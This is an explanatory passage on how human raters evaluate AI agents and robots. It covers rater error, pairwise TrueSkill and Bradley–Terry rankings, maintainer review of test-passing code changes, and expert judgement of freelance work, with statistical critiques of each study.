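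Log probability measures how well an agent predicts what a person did next. For a recording with T time steps, it is

(1/T) × Σ log p(human action at step t | everything observed up to step t)

Log probability is averaged over all steps with equal weight, and at most steps the person does nothing. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, 900 of them idle, and the task depends on one grasp. An agent that raises its probability for the grasp from 1% to 90% improves its score by about 0.0045. An agent that raises its probability for doing nothing from 95% to 96% on the idle steps improves its score by about 0.0094, roughly twice as much, and still can't do the task. As with action matching, the agent also never faces the consequences of its own mistakes.

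The 2020 results show that judging agents by how well they predict human actions can be misleading. The two agents trained by imitation alone predicted human actions better than the two that had also trained through interaction, but raters passed the imitation-only agents 37% and 20% of the time and the other two 57% and 47% of the time.

Scripted probe tasks test the agent's own behaviour. A program gives an instruction such as "Pick up the X" and checks the simulator's state. Somebody has to decide exactly how high the agent must lift each object, and a program can't easily grade an answer to "what are you looking at right now". The tasks also cover only a small part of what people ask for. They can identify very poor agents, but the team found them much less informative once agents reached a certain level of competence.

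The reported p-values imply that the first two comparisons used only about 19 agents. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85, so the suite's advantage over scripted tasks is less certain than it appears.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a follow-up by the same team, provides more direct evidence against the scripted tasks. The team trained an agent using the rewards from six of them. It did well on those six but poorly on a new version of the suite, and it struggled when people gave it instructions live. The team says this is because the agent couldn't generalise to the variety of things people ask for. Another agent, which learned from people's marks of progress and mistakes, succeeded in 89% of live interactions.

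The new suite had 162 scenarios from games in which the setters had tried to find instructions that would defeat the agent. One agent had trained with replayed human setters and another with a model that imitated setters. The two had scored about the same with live setters and on the original suite, but their scores differed on these harder scenarios. A suite's success rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios its designers picked.

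### How often the raters were wrong

The team regularly mixed in anchor cases, which it called reference episodes. Annotators reached close to 90% balanced accuracy on them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes marked as successes and the share of failures marked as failures.

If both error rates were 10%, the formula given earlier would give an observed success rate of 0.1 + 0.8s for a true rate of s. A perfect agent would score 90%, and a real gap of ten points between two agents would shrink to eight. The agents would still rank in the same order, as long as the error rates were the same for every agent.

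Expert human players scored close to 100% on the suite, so annotators must rarely have marked a clean success as a failure. They probably made more mistakes on clumsy or ambiguous play, which would penalise a clumsy agent more than a smooth one that completed the same tasks.

Average human players scored only about 73%. To find out why, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures:

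| Source of the failure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was imprecise | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Annotator was too strict | 15 |
| Result was ambiguous | 15 |
| Annotator marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

The strict annotators failed players for typing an unnecessary message, or for building a row of potted plants with some on their sides. Most of the ambiguous cases involved colours, such as shades of pink, or the number of objects in a room.

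The average human score should have been about 76% if the 11 plain mistakes were the only wrong verdicts, or about 84% if all 41 episodes in the last three rows were really successes. The review covered only episodes marked as failures, so it could only raise the score.

The team's best agents had reached the average human score by then. But a quarter of the failures in the sample came from people who hadn't tried, so matching that average is a weaker result than it sounds.

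The team argued that rating errors add little variance to the results. This is fair for random errors over 1,600 recordings, but if the raters were all too strict, the score would still be lower.

### What a recording leaves out

After the agent takes over, nobody is playing the setter, so the setter's avatar stands still. The team doesn't replay the original setter's actions because they would rarely make sense as responses to what the agent does. The suite therefore can't test a two-way conversation, or a task in which the agent has to hand something over. The 2020 version did continue the replay, and for this reason it left out "hand me" and "do two things in a row" instructions.

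Splitting a conversation into several one-turn scenarios helps only a little, because each turn begins from what a person said earlier, so the agent never has to recover from its own confusing reply.

A recording also hides how slow an agent is, because the simulator can wait for the agent to choose each action and the finished video still looks normal. Many of the team's agents ran at about half of real-time speed, and its best agent was too large for live sessions. Scoring recordings let the team test large agents before making them fast, but a high score didn't show that an agent was fast enough to use.

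Replacing a live setter with a replayed one seems to matter little for tasks that need no back-and-forth. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, raters passed the best agent on 57.0% of rollouts with a replayed setter and 59.0% with a live one. A live setter can step out of the agent's way, which may explain the small difference. Raters judged both sets from recordings, so the comparison doesn't show whether people judge differently when they take part themselves.

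The method also requires restoring the simulator to an exact earlier state. The team thought this probably wouldn't work outside simulation, where someone would have to put every object back. Robot researchers mostly rate complete runs instead.

### Human success marks in 2025 and 2026

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays 3D video games with a keyboard and mouse. Programs judge many of its tasks, for example by reading text on the screen. For tasks in six commercial games where a check would be hard to write, people watch the video and judge whether the agent succeeded. The team collects five independent ratings per video because raters don't always agree.

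If five raters were each right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right 99% of the time. But in the 2022 review, strictness and ambiguity accounted for 30 of the 41 doubtful verdicts, and extra raters may well share those problems. Using five raters therefore protects much better against inattention than against unclear instructions.

The SIMA Team also compared the agent with human players, who often ran out of time because some tasks lasted only three seconds. The team therefore reports human scores with and without the time limits. SIMA 2 comes close to the time-limited human score in many games, but the team warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because people and agents fail for different reasons.

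Other recent projects report how far their raters agreed:

- *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing the data that robots learn from, had two experts label robot runs independently. They saw the video and the robot's logs but not the system's own verdict.
- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had graduate students judge agents that operate phones, using video, screenshots and the agents' reasoning. The students settled disagreements by discussion.
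- *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of video games, had people rate progress on a five-level scale without knowing which model was playing.
- *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) had people judge videos of a surgical robot that a model had generated to predict what the robot would do.

| Project | Recordings | Raters per recording | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboLineage* | 500 | 2 | 97.0% on success or failure |
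| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 931 | 2 to 4 | 88.4% of pairs on success or failure |
| *PlaySuite* | 60 | 6 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.624; 93.0% of pairs within one level |
| *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* | Three generated runs per trial | 2 | Intraclass correlation 0.811 |

These figures are not directly comparable. The phone agents succeeded on 52.8% of runs, so 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77. In *PlaySuite*, two people choosing levels at random would land within one level of each other 52% of the time, so 93.0% is less impressive than it looks. The older figure from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* needs even more caution. Individual raters matched the majority verdict on 87.6% of human solvers' episodes, but each rater's own vote counted towards that majority. Raters also passed more than 90% of human episodes, so someone who passed every episode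 without watching it would probably have matched the majority about as often.

Agreement was high for physical robots, where the result is often easy to see. *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), which scored pairs of robots by hand on jobs such as spreading a bed throw, reports 93.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.856. People find it harder to agree on why a robot failed. The *RoboLineage* experts agreed on the main phase in which a run went wrong 91.0% of the time, six points lower than their agreement on the outcome.

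Written criteria can make a single mark more informative. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), annotators answer three yes/no questions about each robot run: whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it. They attribute a failed run to the first step that went wrong. In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed a humanoid robot's trial only if it met every criterion without a safety violation. They did not accept the robot's acknowledgement of a command as evidence that it had carried it out. The robot passed 92% of trials of single abilities but only 63.3% of trials of complete tasks. Physical trials are slow, though, and each complete task had only ten. In one task, the robot had to find a person by clothing colour and give them a high five. It succeeded in five of the ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 76%.

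Raters can judge every recording correctly and still get the robot's success rate wrong if the recordings are misleading. The two raters in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* agreed well, but the generated videos showed success rates 14 percentage points higher on average than the real robot achieved. The gap grew to 32.5 points when the developers left failed runs out of the video model's training data.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. It describes human verdicts as costly and sometimes inconsistent, but closest to what the task's designer intended, which is why developers use them to train cheaper automatic judges. It also finds that researchers report an automatic judge's rate of agreement with people far more often than those people's own error rate. Reference episodes like DeepMind's can measure that error rate, which agreement between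 raters cannot, provided that someone has established the correct verdicts more carefully than an ordinary rater would.

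## People comparing two rollouts side by side

Raters can disagree about how strictly to mark a recording, especially when the task has no clear threshold for success. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set agents four such tasks in the video game Minecraft. In one, the agent had to "build a beautiful waterfall" and then take a scenic picture of it. Raters comparing two videos only have to say which waterfall is better, so they don't have to decide how beautiful a waterfall must be to count as a success, as they would if they marked each video on its own.

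Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, chose tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. These included finding a cave, building an animal pen beside a village house and putting two animals of the same kind in it, and building a house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, also ask how anyone would score an agent that completes only part of a task, and keep that score consistent with other agents' scores. People comparing two rollouts side by side don't need such a scale.

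### From two videos to a verdict

Each team submitted one agent per task. The organisers ran all the agents in the same set of test worlds, recorded videos of them, and then arranged matches. A match compares two agents on the same task and the same seed, the number from which Minecraft generates a world. Both agents therefore start in the same place with the same surroundings, so neither can win just because it started next to a cave.

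A rater reads the task description that the teams received, watches the two videos and decides which agent did better or declares a draw. The 2021 proposal added a calibration step, in which raters first see example attempts and how good each one is. The organisers chose the pairings they expected to be most informative and kept collecting verdicts until the ranking was reasonably stable, which took thousands of comparisons in 2021.

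### How TrueSkill updates a rating

The organisers turned the verdicts into ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it in *TrueSkill(TM)* as a generalisation of the Elo ratings used in chess. It replaces Elo's single number for each player with a mean μ, the current best guess of the player's skill, and an uncertainty σ, the standard deviation of that guess.

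TrueSkill assumes that an agent performs a little above or below its true skill in any one match. Let β be the size of this variation. When a winner W beats a loser L, the update is

c² = 2β² + σ_W² + σ_L²

winner's mean rises by (σ_W² / c) × v

loser's mean falls by (σ_L² / c) × v

The factor v measures how surprising the result was. It is about 0.80 when the two means were equal, larger when the weaker agent won, and close to zero when a strong favourite won. Both uncertainties shrink after the match.

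Suppose two new agents each start with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33, and β is 4.17. Ignoring draws, c is 13.2, so the winner's mean rises by (69.4 / 13.2) × 0.80, or about 4.2, to 29.2. The loser's mean falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. If the loser had instead already played many matches and had an uncertainty of only 1, the winner's mean would rise to 30.4, but the loser's would fall by less than 0.1, because one defeat is weak evidence against a long record.

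When two agents draw, the rating system takes points from the higher-rated agent and gives them to the lower-rated one, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes for chatbot ratings. This treats the draw as evidence that the agents are equally skilled, whether both did the task perfectly or both went off task and accomplished nothing.

### Combining the four tasks

A team's prize depended on all four tasks, so the organisers had to put the ratings on a common scale. The proposal planned to subtract the mean of all the agents' ratings on a task and divide by their standard deviation (sd). The organisers ended up using

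(x − mean) / max(sd, 1)

and averaging the four results. The floor of 1 matters when all the agents perform about equally. Their ratings then barely differ, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones.

This happened with the house-building task in 2021, where nobody made much progress. The normalised scores that Shah and colleagues published imply a standard deviation of only about 0.09 for the house ratings, while the uncertainty of a single agent's rating was typically around 0.7. Without the floor on the standard deviation, the organisers would have multiplied differences that were mostly noise by about 11.

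The last column below shows what the top four teams would have scored without the floor, calculated from the published scores.

| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average | Average without floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

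KAIROS would have dropped from first place to fourth. The floor was a sensible choice, but the order of the prizes depended on it as well as on the raters. KAIROS also owed its win almost entirely to the waterfall task, where it was far ahead of everyone else. It was slightly below average at finding caves and building houses.

### Draws and unstable rankings

In 2021, 80% of the verdicts were draws. Out of 1,000 comparisons, then, only about 200 favoured one agent over the other.

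Shah and colleagues say that a rerun might have ranked the top three teams differently, and a rough calculation supports this. If each task score has an uncertainty of about 0.7 and the errors are independent, an average over four tasks has an uncertainty of about 0.35, and the difference between two such averages has an uncertainty of about 0.5. First and third place were only 0.12 apart. Even the 0.50 gap between third and fourth, which the organisers considered large, is no bigger than this uncertainty.

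The public leaderboard, which ran during the competition, was even less reliable. Paying raters throughout would have cost too much, so the organisers planned to have participants compare each other's agents, with help from any willing Minecraft players, but too few comparisons were made. The final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard, so teams had spent months without useful feedback on whether their changes helped. Shah and colleagues recommended that future organisers make the leaderboard accurate or remove it.

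*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers changed the rating procedure for 2022. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, instead of using a small group of contractors. Workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of 99% and a pass in a Minecraft quiz, and had to justify each verdict in writing. The organisers read the justifications and removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 comparisons from 65 workers.

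Draws fell to 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls, and 44% for both pens and houses. It is tempting to credit the new procedure, but several other things had changed:

- The raters were different people on a different platform, as Milani and colleagues point out.
- The agents were better. Teams could start from a model that already knew how to move around Minecraft, so their agents differed more in what they managed to build.
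- The 2022 matches included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, and raters should find these easy to tell from the rest.

The fall in draws is one reason to ask for written justifications. Another is that the organisers could use them to find bad answers. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which asks people to compare videos of simulated robots, also reports that requiring a justification made the verdicts more accurate.

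Even careful raters declare draws when two agents are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median draw rate of 21.1% among pairs of chatbots with nearly even win rates. Telling which chatbot in such a pair is better takes thousands of judgements. Discarding the draws doesn't solve this, because it makes the raters look more decisive than they were.

### Asking what each agent did better

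The 2022 raters also answered specific questions about each task. Milani and colleagues released the answers in BEDD, a dataset that took the raters 273 hours to produce and contains 27,905 judgements on 17 agents, including two human players.

For the waterfall task, the first two questions were whether the player in each video created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. For the other questions, the rater compared the players and judged which moved more efficiently, chose a better location, took a better picture and seemed more human-like.

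These answers can explain a rating. The agent from GoUp, the winning team in 2022, created waterfalls at close to the human rate but did poorly on everything else the raters considered, including its choice of location and its picture. A checker that only looked for flowing water would have rated it nearly level with the experts. On the cave task, raters thought GoUp's agent searched sensible areas but struggled to find caves. Milani and colleagues suggest that the agent's cave recognition was at fault, a diagnosis that is more useful to a developer than a low rating.

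The random agent served as a check on the raters, because it should lose on nearly every question. It may well do better than an agent that tries to build when the question is about harm to a village, since pressing random keys rarely causes any. If it did well on anything else, the raters' answers would be suspect. It came last on all four tasks, with an average of −1.35, while the two experts scored 2.17 and 2.43.

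This is an easy test, though. It can expose raters who click without watching, but raters who reliably rank a random agent last may still be unable to order two similar agents. A harder test would use a pair of recordings whose correct order is known but not obvious.

### Human-likeness as a separate question

An agent can do a task well without behaving like a human, so evaluators who care about human-likeness have to ask about it separately. The 2021 competition awarded a prize for the most human-like agent, which KAIROS also won. Raters compared agents in the same way, but judged only how human-like their behaviour was, regardless of how well they did the task.

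To study this question, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, trained two agents to run to a target on a large map in a commercial video game. The symbolic agent received only a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the target, while the hybrid agent also received a coarse depth image. Both learned to reach the target reliably.

Sixty Microsoft employees then watched ten pairs of videos each and answered "Which video is more likely to be human?" Half compared human players with the hybrid agent and identified the human 84% of the time. The other half compared human players with the symbolic agent and were right 77% of the time. Participants could usually tell the agents from humans even though both agents succeeded at the task.

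Results were less stable when the agents were compared with each other. Both groups also judged four pairs of videos comparing the hybrid agent with the symbolic one. The first group picked the hybrid agent 78% of the time and the second only 62%, although Devlin and colleagues had matched the characteristics of the videos across the groups. This may be because people's idea of human-like movement shifted with the other videos they had seen. If so, the result of a comparison depends partly on which other videos people judge.

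Devlin and colleagues also trained programs to predict the verdicts. The best could tell people from agents with 85% accuracy, but all of them did badly when both videos showed agents, so they would be of little use for measuring whether a new agent is more human-like than the last one.

Two years later, *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) presented an agent whose navigation judges could not distinguish from a person's. But "human-like" is still a vague standard. As *BEDD* notes, raters may have a beginner or an expert in mind, and an agent that convincingly imitates a beginner might never finish building the house.

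### A good rating without a finished task

Pairwise ratings don't show whether any agent did the task, which is their main weakness. TrueSkill predicts match results from the differences between agents' mean ratings. Adding ten points to every mean would leave the predictions unchanged, so no particular rating means that an agent did the task. Some agent comes first even if all of them fail. In 2021 the best cave-finding agents clearly beat the baseline, a simple agent the organisers had trained to imitate human players, but they found caves much less often than people do.

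For the same reason, scores from different groups of agents can't be compared. The baseline averaged −0.21 in 2021 and −0.32 in 2022, when it started from the more capable model described above. The 2022 baseline was probably the better agent, but it faced stronger competition, and the two human experts raised the average from which the organisers measured every score. It's also impossible to tell from the winning scores, 0.67 for KAIROS in 2021 and 0.73 for GoUp in 2022, which team had the better agent. To compare the two years, the organisers would have had to enter some of the 2021 agents in the 2022 matches.

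Letting raters reject both results partly solves this problem. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a design for such a system but reports no measurements of real agents. Users submit a task, two agents carry it out on identical virtual desktops, and a judge who doesn't know which agent is which compares the results. The judge can choose a winner, declare a tie, or declare both results unacceptable. The last option distinguishes cases where both agents failed from ordinary ties. A rating doesn't show how often judges chose that option, so evaluators should also publish the count.

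### Comparing robots in pairs

Robot researchers have adopted pairwise comparison because conditions only have to match within each pair. Two laboratories can't easily reproduce the same room, lighting and objects, but one laboratory can run two robot policies (the programs that control a robot) one after the other in the same place.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, tried this with seven policies at seven universities. An evaluator arranged a scene, made up a task and ran two policies without knowing which they were. The evaluator then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, said which was better and explained why. After 612 comparisons, the researchers ranked the policies with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which in its basic form gives the probability that A beats B as

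1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two policies' strengths. Their version also estimates the difficulty of the tasks, because a very easy or very hard task reveals little about which policy is stronger.

To test the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The reference ranking ordered the policies by their average progress scores across all runs. The pairwise ranking matched this reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The comparison somewhat favours the pairwise method, since the reference used the same tasks and evaluators. Still, the fixed test was supposed to predict how policies would do on varied tasks in varied places, and it predicted this poorly.

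Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. Progress scores are the better first check on whether the robot did the task, because a preference may reflect style.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest study so far, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries and factories. It tested five policies built for robots and three general-purpose AI models, and recorded both which did better and whether each one completed its task.

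The results show that a policy can outperform an average opponent and still fail most tasks. When the system that made more progress counted as the winner, a policy called MolmoAct2 had an expected score of 58% to 77% against an average opponent, depending on the type of task. It completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks, and no system completed more than 13% in any category.

Nguyen and colleagues base their main ranking on completed tasks. They use the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams:

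probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The model's estimate of the task's difficulty falls if both systems succeed and rises if both fail. Scoring both outcomes as ordinary draws would lose this distinction.

The Rasch model also shows why win rates alone can't give the success rate. Take two systems with abilities of 1 and 0. On a task of difficulty 3, they succeed about 12% and 5% of the time, and on a task of difficulty −3, about 98% and 95% of the time. In both cases, when exactly one of them succeeds, it is the stronger system 73% of the time. The difficulty cancels out, so the win rate is the same whether both systems usually fail or usually succeed.

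Even thousands of comparisons did not produce a stable ranking for every robot. Random samples of about 1,123 comparisons ranked 90% of system pairs in the same order as the full data, and reaching 95% took about 4,755. These figures overstate the agreement because each sample is part of the data it is compared with. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a stricter test by splitting the sites into two halves and ranking the systems on each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for two of the robots, but on only 59% for the SO-101, a low-cost arm, compared with the 50% expected from random orderings.

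## Experts deciding whether finished work is acceptable

An agent can come first in a side-by-side ranking even if nobody would use its work. For professional tasks, evaluators can instead ask someone who normally receives such work whether they would accept it. Maintainers already decide which changes go into a software project, and clients decide whether a logo is worth paying for. They notice faults that no test covers, such as code that the next developer won't understand. But their verdicts depend on their own standards, which they may apply inconsistently.

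### Maintainers reviewing code that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as a success if it passes the project's unit tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer reviews a proposed change and either merges it into the project or asks for revisions. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of how often maintainers would merge changes that pass the tests.

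Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran on five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, in private copies of the projects restored to their state before the fix. Nobody told them whether a person or an agent had written a change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far it had got towards a version they could merge. Unlike in their usual work, they had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every proposed change. Whitfill and colleagues also asked them to ignore missing tests because the agents had not been told to write any, and this allowance favoured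 the agents.

The main analysis counts every change that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection, so the maintainers mostly reviewed changes that had passed. To check this shortcut, they also reviewed 31 failing changes across 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one task. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that the analysis counted few good changes as rejections.

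Whitfill and colleagues also mixed in 47 anchor cases, which were human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%), so a maintainer's rejection of an agent's change is weaker evidence against the agent than it seems.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the automated score. Whitfill and colleagues then divided acceptance rates by 0.68, so that an agent whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. This reduced the gap to 24 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that maintainers would never merge about half of the passing changes. By these figures, the share is 60% without the adjustment and about 42%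 with it.

The maintainers chose among three reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the extra passing changes for poor quality alone, so its acceptance rate was hardly higher. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

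### Whether dividing by 68% is fair

The adjustment assumes that maintainers' inconsistency affects human and AI work in the same proportion. The formula for an imperfect checker, given earlier, shows what that requires. If all 47 human changes were good, maintainers accept good work 68% of the time. Let f be the share of bad changes that they accept by mistake, and o the share of the agents' passing changes that they accept, which is about 0.40. The share of those changes that are really good is then

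s = (o − f) / (0.68 − f)

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that f is zero, meaning maintainers never accept bad work, and gives 59%. If they accept one bad change in ten, the answer is 52%, and if they accept one in five, it is 42%. We can't tell from the anchor cases which rate is right, because the projects had merged all of those changes. Including some changes that the projects had refused would have provided an estimate of f.

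Other errors would make the adjustment too small. The human changes are part of the projects' history, so a maintainer may have recognised some and accepted them with little scrutiny. Maintainers may also have guessed from the style that an agent wrote a change and judged it more harshly. Either way, they would accept good but unfamiliar AI-written code less than 68% of the time.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A result of 32 out of 47 is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 15 and 29 points. The study's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

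Most of the rejected human changes seem to have been close to acceptable. Maintainers rated the average human change as 90% of the way to mergeable, and rated about 85% of human changes as at least 80% of the way. When Whitfill and colleagues counted any change above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap for agents shrank from 35 points to 24. Dividing the agents' success rate by the 85% human baseline would reduce the gap to about 18 points.

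The method heavily affects the size of the gap, but not whether there is one. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted 40% or less of good human changes, and the data rule that out.

### What the study can't settle

Whitfill and colleagues don't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model is more than a year old. The study shows how far a test score can differ from acceptance, but not how large the difference is for agents in late 2026.

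The evidence on trends is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When Whitfill and colleagues kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The three projects don't agree either:

| Project | Adjusted gap (points) | How much faster the automated score rose (points a year) | Standard error |
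|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap appears in all three projects, though in scikit-learn it was, if anything, narrowing. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between their gaps may be due to the reviewers as much as the projects.

### METR's smaller study from 2025

METR had compared tests with review once before, on a much smaller scale. For its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed all the human-written tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge without more work.

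Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one didn't implement the core feature correctly. One agent wrote a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. It passed all 26 of the project's tests and did the same job as the human version. But it didn't use an existing helper function, added needless checks, and lacked proper tests and documentation. The reviewer thought it needed 15 more minutes of work.

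Zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of nearly 50%. The reviewers were also not maintainers of the projects, knew that an agent had written the code, and reviewed no human changes for comparison. By the standards of the 2026 study, we therefore can't tell how strict they were.

The 0% and 40% results are less contradictory than they appear because the tasks and review standards differed. Human solutions averaged over 500 lines in the 2025 tasks and about 17 in the 2026 sample, so there was more to get wrong in the 2025 tasks. The 2025 reviewers also required tests, which all four passing attempts lacked, while the 2026 maintainers had instructions to ignore tests.

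In the older study, METR estimated how long the four passing attempts would take to repair, which a yes-or-no verdict does not show. The average was 26 minutes, on tasks that took the original developers about 1.3 hours. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that a developer could save time by starting from work that no maintainer would accept as it stood.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

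Reviewers' verdicts on code can be compared with test results, but an animation or a floor plan usually has no tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such work, built from 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The projects include product designs, 3D models, videos, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each comes with the brief, any input files and the professional's finished work.

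The evaluator reads the brief, studies the professional's work and then inspects the agent's. The instructions say to think like a reasonable client and to give one of three marks:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
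3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall.

Evaluators justify each mark in writing and may stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. If the professional's work has small faults, evaluators must forgive similar faults in the agent's. Three people rate each project independently, and the majority decides. The headline metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects marked 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

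The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of reliability, because the agents of 2025 failed almost everything. If the figure measures agreement between pairs of raters, and each rater passed 5% of the work, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.41. If each passed 3%, chance agreement would be 94.2% and kappa would be close to zero. When evaluators compared two agents' work, with a tie allowed, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They rarely chose opposite winners, though, so in most disagreements one evaluator called a tie and the other picked a winner.

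The audits have a similar weakness. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass, which guards well against false passes. To look for false fails, two of them re-rated 50 randomly chosen projects and found no mistakes, which puts the error rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But the best agent scored only 2.5%, so if 5% of its fails had been wrong, its true rate would have been about 7%, nearly three times the published figure.

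Scores have risen quickly since then. Manus led in October 2025 with 2.5%, and by July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the same standard for the newer models, with people judging each result against a paid professional's. Rating errors could not plausibly account for a rise of nearly 39 points.

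The old 94.4% agreement figure doesn't apply to these scores, however. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, gives the same figure on its leaderboard page. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved, because early failures were often obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. An agent that passes 41% of projects produces far more borderline cases, and raters need new anchor cases and probably more time to judge them.

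The evaluators also know which work came from an agent, unlike METR's maintainers, and their training covers the typical faults of AI-made work. This may help them find real defects, or make them harsher. Whoever runs the evaluation could measure how strict the standard is by paying a second freelancer to do each project and submitting the result for rating as if an agent had made it. The share of this work rated acceptable would be the equivalent of METR's 68%.

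The index covers only some kinds of freelance work, so 41.3% is not the share of all freelance work that an agent can do. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. It also leaves out content writing because agents could already do much of it, and this exclusion lowers the score. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they warn that its tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that agents can take over whole professions.

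### Experts comparing an agent's work with a colleague's

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. For a subset of 220 tasks, an expert in the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which is a human professional's. The expert then ranks the pieces of work. The headline metric is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties.

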